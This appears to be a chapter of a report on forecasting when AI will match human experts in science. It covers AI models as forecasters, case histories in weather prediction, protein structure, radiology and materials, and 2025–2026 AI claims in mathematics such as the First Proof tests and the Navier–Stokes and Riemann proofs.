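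Both advances required laboratory work with slow feedback. The difference may be that one success was enough to prove that cloning was possible, while a cancer treatment has to work in many patients. Yokoo attributes the cloning error to the use of a median, which hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. Keeping the whole range of answers, as the LEAP panel does, would at least show that such people exist.

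Surveys also miss whatever their organisers don't ask about. 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched all the surveys for topics that mention AI. They found 14 in 1992, one in 2005 and none in 2010, shortly before deep learning transformed the field. The 2025 survey has 44, including AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment, which is close to the whole-process threshold.

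### AI models as forecasters of science

Researchers can score AI models on thousands of forecasts at once, because a model can answer questions about events that happened after its training data ends. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,760 advances in eight disciplines that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, forecast whether each advance would happen, by what method and when.

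Each answer's timing score is e^(−0.1 × months of error), so the right month scores 1, an error of six months 0.55, and an error of a year 0.30. The table shows the average score for five disciplines, with the constant error that would produce that average.

| Discipline | Average timing score | Equivalent error |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.481 | 7 months |
| Medicine | 0.286 | 13 months |
| Biology | 0.272 | 13 months |
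| Physics | 0.236 | 14 months |
| Chemistry | 0.198 | 16 months |

The models predicted the timing of advances much better in AI than in other sciences. The questions may partly explain this, because some of the AI events are record scores on benchmarks, which follow a visible trend, while the events in the natural sciences are papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The order of the other disciplines doesn't follow feedback speed, since medicine is ahead of physics. The table measures how well models predict dates, so it doesn't show where AI will match experts first.

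Every model tended to give dates that were too late. GPT-5.4, for example, predicted November 2029 for a finding about painkillers that appeared in December 2025, which scores 0.01. Wu and colleagues conclude that AI models are too conservative about timing, but their choice of events would produce some of this error even in a perfect forecaster. Suppose an advance is equally likely to come in any year from 2025 to 2034, and a forecaster sensibly predicts 2029. Her forecast counts as four years too late if the advance comes in 2025, but it isn't counted at all if the advance comes in 2033, because the collection includes only advances that have already happened.

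The same problem affects the comparison with a simple rule that gives every event the same date. The rule scored 0.857 on the events used to test GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. But the rule's date was the average of the true dates, which nobody could have known in advance. A fairer rule would use only what was known when the model's training data ended.

Wu and colleagues also wrote questions about the future, which avoid part of this problem. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, was 79.6%, and they asked models when it would reach 83%. All the models gave dates later than May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. This is another case where forecasts of progress on a test were too slow, though they could be scored this soon only because AI improved quickly.

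The yes-or-no questions are stronger evidence that the models forecast poorly. Each was about whether a specific advance would happen by a given date, and some described real findings altered into outcomes that had not happened. All six models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models did much better at choosing the successful method from four options, where GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time. They can often identify a plausible method for achieving a result without being able to predict whether anyone will achieve it.

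People did better than GPT-4o in a small comparison on 100 advances in AI. Both had the same background material. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and scored 0.65 on timing, compared with 52.5% and 0.54 for GPT-4o. But they took part after many of the events had happened. Although Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, they may have remembered roughly how far AI had come. GPT-4o was also far from the best model by 2026.

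AI forecasters have done better on general questions than on new scientific findings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better), close to the superforecasters' 0.081 and better than the median member of the public. Assuming the models kept improving at the same rate, the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The results are consistent because general questions often have a long record of similar events from which a model can estimate a probability, while a new scientific finding has happened at most once.

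## Case histories: weather, protein structure, radiology and materials

A forecaster setting dates for a new sub-field can look at how AI fared in others. Weather forecasting, protein structure, radiology and materials science are among the most cited cases. In each, someone made a public forecast or claim that people can now compare with what happened.

### Weather forecasting

A traditional weather forecast has two main steps. First, in data assimilation, a weather centre combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its previous forecast to estimate the present state of the whole atmosphere. A physics model then starts from this estimate, called the analysis, and solves equations for how the air will move.

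In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021) asked whether neural networks could replace both steps. They thought it "not inconceivable" that physics models would one day become obsolete, but only after "a number of fundamental breakthroughs". Earlier attempts to replace the whole process had produced forecasts at most a day ahead or used a small part of the available data. The paper gave no date or probability.

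The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics model is widely considered the best in the world, was also cautious. In *Machine learning at ECMWF*, a ten-year roadmap from January 2021, ECMWF set 13 milestones through 2025. They covered training courses, hardware, and using machine learning to speed up parts of the physics model, but not a learned model that makes forecasts by itself. The roadmap set no scientific milestones because it "would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs". Only one of the 25 research projects listed in its appendix was about using neural networks to make the forecast.

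On a slide for an ECMWF workshop, Peter Dueben, the roadmap's first author, described opinion as ranging from machine learning having no long-term effect within ten years to it replacing conventional models. He wrote that the uncertainty was "still very large", which was a fair description of what people knew but can't be scored as a forecast.

Machine-learning weather models began to rival physics-based ones in 2022. By 2023, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast were about as accurate as ECMWF's single best forecast, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026). ECMWF started testing its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in October 2023 and put it into operational use on 25 February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts from slightly different starting points to show how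 uncertain the forecast is. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI models that December (WVTF, *NOAA and the AI frontier*, 2026).

These models learned from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running data assimilation on old observations. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how AIFS was trained. The model receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. In a later phase, it feeds its predictions back into itself until it can forecast three days ahead in twelve steps. The main phase used data from 1979 to 2022, about 64,000 six-hour steps. Training takes about three days, and a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one chip. NOAA's global physics model takes about two and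 a half hours and can use tens of thousands of processors.

Feedback is just as plentiful. Developers can test a model on past weather records immediately and can check each new forecast within days. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's two ensembles at 9,246 weather stations over 153 days, which gives up to 1.4 million checks for each forecast length.

AI's lead depends on what is being forecast. Moldovan and colleagues found AIFS better than the physics model on most variables and at most forecast lengths. But Kocsis and Baran found that the physics ensemble predicted wind speed near the ground substantially better at every forecast length up to 15 days. Statistical corrections to both removed most of the gap, and the rest was mainly in short-range forecasts. Part of the difference may come from grid spacing, which is about 9 km in the physics model and about 30 km in the AI model.

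Schultz and colleagues correctly identified some of the obstacles. They warned that extreme events are too rare to learn from easily. At any one place in Germany, for example, hourly rainfall exceeds 25 mm fewer than ten times a decade. The test version of AIFS predicted too little heavy rain, too much drizzle and sometimes negative rainfall. ECMWF improved the rain forecasts by building physical limits into the network, which Schultz and colleagues had expected to be necessary. They wrongly expected a learned system to need several networks, each trained for particular products. AIFS uses a single network to predict temperature, wind, rain, cloud and soil moisture.

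Whether the "fundamental breakthroughs" happened is a matter of opinion. AIFS is built from graph networks and a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and both existed before 2021. One could argue that no breakthrough was needed, or that adapting these networks to the atmosphere was the breakthrough.

AI now makes operational weather forecasts, but it has not yet replaced the whole forecasting process, which is what Schultz and colleagues asked about. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction*, about a project with 17 national weather services, notes that operational AI systems still rely on traditional data assimilation for their starting point. They also depend on it for training. Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, quotes a NOAA official who credits much of the AI models' skill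 to analysis data, most of which came from the older physics-based systems. NOAA still runs those physics models alongside its AI models, and one of its new products combines 31 forecasts from each.

ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype weather-forecasting system that learns only from observations, without analysis or reanalysis. It reads the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and can produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. In the year before November 2026, it moved from past cases to live data, but it uses only some of the available instruments and is not yet operational.

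In weather forecasting, AI has come closer to the task threshold than to the other three arrival thresholds. The comparison is with a physics model rather than a person, and AI has matched or beaten that model for many variables but not all.

### Protein structure

Structural biologists had an agreed test long before AI could pass it. Since 1994 they have run the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. Teams receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and submit a predicted shape, which independent assessors compare with the measured one.

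The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein that the prediction places correctly. The organisers informally considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. Forecasters therefore had a threshold, a test every two years and a neutral judge.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the 2018 structure-prediction contest with a typical score below 60 on the hardest proteins. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist then at Harvard, wrote afterwards that the field had made about twice its usual progress. He thought that if that pace continued, predicting a protein's overall shape might count as solved after two more contests, or four years. AlphaFold 2 reached that point at the next contest, in 2020, with a median score of about 92 over all proteins and 87 on the hardest.

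AlQuraishi expected slower progress than occurred, but his estimate was much closer than one based on the field's earlier history would have been. The contest had run for over twenty years before 2018, and progress on the hardest proteins had been slow for much of that time. He did better because he gave most weight to the latest results. This approach would have misled him if 2018 had been a lucky year, which he couldn't have known from one contest.

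AlphaFold crossed the task threshold in 2020. The comparison was stricter than usual because the standard was a measurement rather than an expert's guess. Kohli, of DeepMind, reports that a free database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins and that over three million people in 190 countries have used it. These figures show how widely biologists use the predictions, but not how many discoveries depended on them.

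The word "solved" applied to a narrow question, since AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, though Epoch AI found that such predictions for possible drugs were still unreliable in 2025. The open research questions Kohli lists include how proteins change shape and what they do.

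These neighbouring problems are harder, as the theory of data and feedback would suggest. Most of the measured structures that AlphaFold learned from show a protein in one position, so they contain little information about how proteins move. They contain even less about what a drug does to a patient. A drug can fit its target perfectly and still fail because the liver breaks it down, or because the target turns out not to matter in the disease. A forecaster who in 2020 moved all her dates for drug discovery forward by as much as her date for protein structure would have made a serious mistake.

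### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, made the best-known failed forecast in this area. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He considered it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years (by 2021), then added that it might take ten (until late 2026).

Hinton had good reasons to expect fast progress. Hospitals stored huge numbers of digital scans, and neural networks had recently become very good at recognising images. In 2017 a Stanford team announced CheXNet, a network that detected pneumonia in a set of 420 chest X-rays better than four radiologists did on average. AI had met the test threshold on that narrow question a year after he spoke.

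The test was easier for AI than the work it represented. It covered one disease, and the answers counted as correct were radiologists' opinions. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues showed that a pneumonia network could do well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but noticeably worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Radiologists who change jobs have this problem much less. The network could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital.

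Feedback in radiology is also slow, despite the large number of images. A scan is available in seconds, but a doctor may need a biopsy, or two years of waiting, to find out whether a faint shadow was cancer, and many scans never get a definite answer.

The number of radiologists went up. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400, an increase of 55% since 2016. American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 radiology training places in 2025. A medical graduate who started the usual five years of training in 2016, despite Hinton's prediction, would have qualified around the date he gave and found plenty of work.

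Hospitals use a lot of AI. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Some of the best evidence of their value is from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, AI rated the risk of each one, and only one radiologist read those with low ratings. Radiologists still made the decisions, but using AI for this part of their task cut the number of readings by 44% without finding fewer cancers. Follow-up results published in 2026 found no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings.

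Amdahl's law helps explain why the job survived. A 2013 study of how radiologists in Vancouver hospitals spent their time found that reading images took up about 36% of it. They also talked to other doctors, supervised scans, carried out procedures and taught. If AI read every image instantly and correctly, the same radiologists could do about 1.6 times as much work (1/0.64). That would be a large gain, but a modest increase in the number of scans doctors order would use up the extra capacity.

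Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists, because that decision depends on the whole job, including law, insurance and the demand for scans. Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking was badly wrong about mathematicians, but it gave physicians and surgeons a 0.4% chance of automation, so it has so far been more accurate than Hinton about radiologists.

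### Materials

Two papers in *Nature* in November 2023 seemed to show that AI had transformed the search for new materials. One, from Google DeepMind, was about a system called GNoME, and the other was about the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California.

GNoME predicts which arrangements of atoms will form stable crystals. DeepMind trained it on about 48,000 materials believed to be stable, 20,000 from experiments and 28,000 from calculations. GNoME proposed new crystals, conventional quantum calculations tested them, and the results became further training data. Kohli reports 2.2 million new materials, of which 380,000 were predicted to be stable enough to be useful. They included 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene and more than 500 that might conduct lithium ions in batteries. He equates this to 800 years of scientific progress.

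The 800-year figure implies that scientists had been finding 475 stable materials a year, but that rate depends heavily on what counts as finding one. The main database of measured inorganic crystals grows by about 12,000 entries a year, and at that rate 380,000 would take 32 years. That isn't a fair rate either, because many of the entries are new measurements of known crystals. Both calculations still compare GNoME's predictions with results that other people had established.

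The A-Lab tried to make materials that its software had chosen from databases of calculated crystals. The software worked out recipes from the scientific literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An X-ray machine then measured the product, and more software identified it. If the recipe had failed, the system tried another. The Berkeley team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

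A group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London soon re-examined the X-ray data. They concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials, because most of the products had been misidentified and the rest were already known. A common problem was that the calculations assumed two metals would occupy separate places in the crystal, but in real crystals they often share the same places at random, which is called disorder. The disordered version of a material was often already in the literature, and its X-ray pattern can be very similar to that of the ordered version, which would have been new.

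The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that combined "novelty, credibility, and utility". Many of the listed compounds contained radioactive elements too scarce to use, and some were minor variations on known crystals. They also thought a compound should not count as a material until someone has shown a use for it.

The replies left the dispute unresolved. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns more carefully, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. That is about 0.2% of the 380,000, but it isn't a success rate because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

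The two sides were using different thresholds. DeepMind had shown that its predictions agreed with a quantum calculation, which is a fast and cheap check. The chemists wanted a new substance in a bottle, with a structure that a specialist had confirmed, and preferably a use. If the field had agreed beforehand on a contest like CASP, one side would have had to concede. The question could have been:

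> If laboratories with no connection to DeepMind try to make 100 crystals drawn at random from GNoME's stable list, will outside crystallographers confirm at least 50 as both correct and new by 31 December 2026? The question is void if nobody makes the attempt by then.

It would very probably have ended up void, because several laboratories could take years to make a sample of 100 crystals, and a crystal structure doesn't tell a chemist how to make the crystal.

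Automated laboratories have continued to develop at Berkeley, Argonne National Laboratory and elsewhere. Kohli acknowledges that there is "further to go" before scientists can design substances to order on a computer. AI has had a clearer, if less spectacular, success in materials science with learned force fields, which are trained on quantum calculations to estimate how atoms push and pull on each other. They let researchers simulate far more atoms for far longer than the quantum calculations would allow. For these simulations, users mostly need the force fields to agree with those calculations.

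### Comparison with the theory

The table below rates these cases in the same way as the map of biology, again by judgement. Radiology and materials have two rows each because their desk-based work differs so much from the rest.

| Work | Data | Feedback speed | Checkability | Physical steps | Total | AI's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting from an analysis | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Task threshold met for many variables |
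| Protein structure prediction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Task threshold met in 2020 |
| Predicting stable crystals | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 | Agrees with calculations; value in the laboratory disputed |
| Reading one kind of scan | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Test threshold met for some diseases; does part of the task |
| A radiologist's whole job | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Not met |
| Making and identifying new materials | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Claimed in 2023 and disputed |

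The order of the rows fits the results well. The two rows with full marks are the two clear successes, and AI has done least where people handle patients or powders. Splitting radiology into two rows also shows that Hinton was roughly right about the fourth row but wrong to draw a conclusion about the fifth from it.

But as with the map of biology, the rater already knew the results. Someone rating crystal prediction in November 2023 might well have given it a 3 for checkability, because a computer can check each crystal, and predicted a success as clear as AlphaFold's. The rating here is 2 because chemists have since shown how much the calculation leaves out.

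The table doesn't help predict dates either. In 2021, weather forecasting already had forty years of data and a daily check on its predictions, yet the experts closest to it declined to predict a learned forecast model. The field changed when a few teams tried large modern networks on the reanalysis data. People forecasting AI progress might have noticed that few had yet tried this, and treated the lack of success as only weak evidence that it was impossible.

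### Why remembered cases mislead

These four cases are a small, non-random sample. People remember AlphaFold because it succeeded and Hinton's forecast because it failed so publicly. Hardly anyone remembers a sub-field with good data where a team tried a neural network, got a mediocre result and moved on.

Suppose that 100 sub-fields have abundant data and fast feedback, and that AI matches the experts in 20 of them within ten years. If people hear about half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, they will know of 10 successes and 4 failures, and conclude that AI succeeds in 71% of such sub-fields when the true figure is 20%.

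The choice of problems adds to this bias. Kohli says his team looks for problems that traditional methods seem unlikely to solve within a decade and whose solution would open up further research. If a company also favours problems that suit AI, as protein folding did, and publicises the ones it solves, its record will support the theory even if the theory doesn't hold for the rest of science.

A better sample would be a list written before the results were known, such as the appendix to ECMWF's roadmap. It gives the status and next steps of 25 machine-learning projects from January 2021, ranging from detecting tropical cyclones to predicting which lightning strikes will start fires. A researcher could rate each project's data and feedback using only the roadmap, and a colleague who hadn't seen the ratings could find out which projects ECMWF went on to use. The results would include the failures,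 though with 25 projects from one institution they would apply mainly to weather.

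## Mathematics: the fullest test so far

Mathematics is the best field for testing forecasts of expert-level AI because people have published predictions about it since the 1950s, and many of them were settled in 2025 and 2026. It also suits AI unusually well, because it has plenty of written data, proof checkers such as Lean and no laboratory work. When AI will match mathematicians therefore depends almost entirely on how good the AI is.

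### Predictions and bets since 1958

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had some reason for confidence, since their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous attempt to derive mathematics from logic. No computer had done this by the deadline. The first good candidate came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that people had chosen for it and that had been open since the 1930s.

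The mathematician Alain Connes took the opposite view in 2000. Explaining why a group of mathematicians had chosen the seven Millennium Prize Problems, he said they "are totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint. He didn't say how long this would remain true, so the claim could be disproved but not confirmed.

In early 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who often disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, estimated the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems within the time limit, enough for gold, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*.

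Yudkowsky won, although he too had thought the result unlikely. His Brier score is at most 0.71 and Christiano's is at least 0.85. Yudkowsky gave the outcome roughly twice the probability that Christiano did, so it is only modest evidence that Yudkowsky understands AI progress better. He did much better than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave the outcome a 2.3% chance.

In another bet, which is still open, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, in March 2025 that by 2030 AI working by itself would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 for about what a human expert costs. Litt offered three-to-one odds, which makes sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%. In early 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose.

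In December 2025 Terence Tao of UCLA, who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, told Live Science that AI would be able to "sweep through the literature" within a few years. He expected it to settle thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. In the same article Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London argued that no AI system had ever produced anything interesting that mathematicians didn't already know. He was describing AI at the time, not making a forecast, and his description was out of date within a year.

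### First Proof

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) includes a weak form of its "AI Capability Conjecture", which is that some AI tools will soon accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, at some expense, with some supervision and some success rate. This is so vague that almost any outcome would satisfy it. The First Proof project has replaced most of the unspecified terms with numbers.

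*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which mathematicians contribute problems that came up in their own research and that they have solved but never posted online, so an AI system can't find the answers by searching and its developer can't have trained it on them. The answers are full proofs, so experts have to grade them.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
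|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Informal discussion | About 30 referees, who didn't know which system wrote what | 30 referees, under the same rule |
| Best public system | 2 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The February score is the least certain. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the organisers tried public models, which produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI said an unreleased model had probably solved five, then six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of these solutions. OpenAI's staff had also worked with the model, and nobody could check how much they had helped.

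In the June test, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves for up to 24 hours without human help. One system solved a problem about random processes by a method that the problem's contributor hadn't thought of, and its proof impressed the referees. Systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's earlier paper, and several solutions reused that paper's wording and even its labels without citing it. The referees also complained that AI solutions covered routine steps meticulously but treated the hard ones too briefly.

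*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) put the best June result at six or seven correct answers. According to First Proof (2026), an academic system called ProofCouncil got nine of ten problems right in October, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven with a single query per problem. Both scores were up by two since June. ProofCouncil calls several models many times and has them check one another's work. It cost $1,888 for the ten problems, compared with $36 for Astra. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, got none right.

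Ten problems are too few to measure progress over two rounds precisely. A system that could solve 80% of such problems would score seven or fewer about a third of the time, and nine or ten slightly more often. But the rise since February is too large to be luck, and it happened while the allowed length of the human proofs more than doubled.

First Proof has no human baseline in the usual sense. At least one person has solved each problem, which is a condition of inclusion, but nobody has measured how many of the ten another specialist would solve in 24 hours. It would probably be well below nine, because few mathematicians know ten fields. The June round used only problems that several leading models had failed in quick trials, so AI may do better on typical problems.

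### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had proved that the speed can become infinite.

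About 10,000 copies of the model, working together as agents, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing would have cost a customer about $22 million. IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI guessed that having the agents work together contributed less than 10% of the success, so their number may matter less than it seems. OpenAI hasn't run the expensive comparison that would settle this.

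The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts four kinds of answer. Two of them allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses such a force. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* explains that most mathematicians study a fluid with no outside force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, describes the proof as apparently eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole. A forecast that "AI will solve Navier–Stokes" would have needed to specify which version.

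Lean can verify that a formal proof has no gaps, but not that the statement at the top of the file is the real problem or that the formal proof matches the paper people will read. Santibañez-Leal, a researcher, reported on 17 September that he had rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof and examined the axioms behind it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the code with the 166-page paper and found differences. For one estimate, for example, the code proves a weaker statement than the paper does, so Lean provides no guarantee that the written argument is correct.

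The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the paper still needs checking line by line.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet ruled on the Navier-Stokes prize. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, describes the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". The institute's rules require a proof to be published and then to stand for at least two years, so September 2028 is the earliest possible date for a prize, and a forecaster who wants an earlier answer has to name another judge. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI has said it won't seek the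 money.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same kind of internal model. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the model to try about 4,000 open problems, usually with a single prompt. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, and each solution took an average of three hours of computing. If each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%.

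Some of the claims are major. One manuscript lowers the exponent in the best known bound on multiplying large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25, although nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice. A second greatly strengthens the known results on the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. A third proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists have used for two decades to explain why some problems are hard to solve even approximately.

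Hindustan Times reports that by mid-October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14. That is 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher because few people have read most of the papers. thezvi argues that mathematicians would love to find mistakes and would have found more by now if there were many. This argument is persuasive for the famous results but less so for hundreds of specialised papers that had been public for only days. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, which suggests that readers should trust the formally checked ones more.

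OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, so its success rate may not hold for mathematics in general. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead drew a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent papers. They gave these to three OpenAI models in turn, passing on only the unsolved ones. The models offered 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A second AI check accepted 84% of these, covering about half of the 200 conjectures, but no expert has confirmed them.

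Many of the solutions were also less impressive than they sound. Roughly 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models were standard objects that a specialist would know to try. Some refuted a conjecture only because its wording mistakenly included a trivial case, such as a graph with a single point. A mathematician would correct the wording, and the real question would remain open.

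The models did much better on these conjectures than OpenAI's system did on its list, even though that system was probably stronger. This is plausible because hundreds of people have failed over decades to solve a famous problem, while only one person may have spent a month trying to prove a conjecture from last spring. A forecast that "AI will solve half of open problems" therefore means little unless it specifies which problems.

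### Claimed and confirmed

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that a fluid can break down without any outside force. This would be stronger than OpenAI's result, since the prize rules allow a force of zero. The table shows how much of each claim others had confirmed by late November.

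| Claim | Who and when | Checked by others | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with a force | OpenAI, 8 September | Lean proof rebuilt | A verified written proof; a prize ruling |
| Solutions to 372 open problems | OpenAI, 6 October | Some errors found and corrected | Expert reading of most papers |
| The Kakeya conjecture (on turning a needle in little space) in every dimension | OpenAI, 26 October | Output is public | Expert judgement |
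| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI, 26 October | Nothing outside a chosen committee | The 1,147-page proof itself |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Several Lean checkers accept the proof | Outside confirmation that the formal statement is the right one |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown without a force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November | Nothing reported | A numerical certificate that the proof needs |

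The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of code. Even if every line is valid, the result could be wrong if the statement at the top of the file doesn't express the real hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves this out when it concludes that the proof could be wrong only if several checking programs all have unnoticed bugs. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement matches the hypothesis. Confirming this is a much smaller job than checking the proof, and James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, was already 98% or 99% sure that the result was correct.

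### The mathematicians' objections

Three days after OpenAI's September announcement, 25 Fields medallists signed a statement describing the goals of AI companies and mathematicians as "severely misaligned". Mint later counted 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other supporters. The signatories' main concern was that solutions would arrive without human understanding. They did not dispute that the proofs were correct.

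Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the methods they invent while working on it. Maynard has found it hard to learn anything from the Navier–Stokes proof, and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, a leading expert on the problem, called the paper "a bit of a Frankenstein of different parts of research". Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand the Riemann proof himself. One response is to study a proof after learning that it is right, and Mint reports that researchers have already built on one or two of OpenAI's results. Another is to make explanation the goal. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes a student contest at Caltech to solve open problems with AI. After protests, the organisers and some of their critics agreed to look for new proofs of old theorems instead.

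For a forecaster, the disagreement is about what counts as a mathematical result. AI has reached the threshold if proving a true theorem is enough, but the forecast should be later if the theorem must also come with an explanation that other mathematicians can use. In that case, someone also has to decide how to test for understanding.

Critics also point out that people still choose the problems. Antonio Auffinger of Northwestern University told The Straits Times (*What AI means for the fate of mathematics*, 2026) that mathematicians will keep "a huge role" because research depends on asking good questions. The First Proof organisers agree that asking good questions is at least as important as proving things, but they have no method for testing whether AI can do it. Nobody has measured how well AI chooses problems, so nobody has shown that it chooses them badly.

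Evidence may soon emerge on whether AI can produce new theory. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said in September that AI still wasn't making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new link between distant areas. If Alpöge's proof is right, either the work with Claude produced one of these or the expectation was wrong. Experts will have to understand the proof before they can say which.

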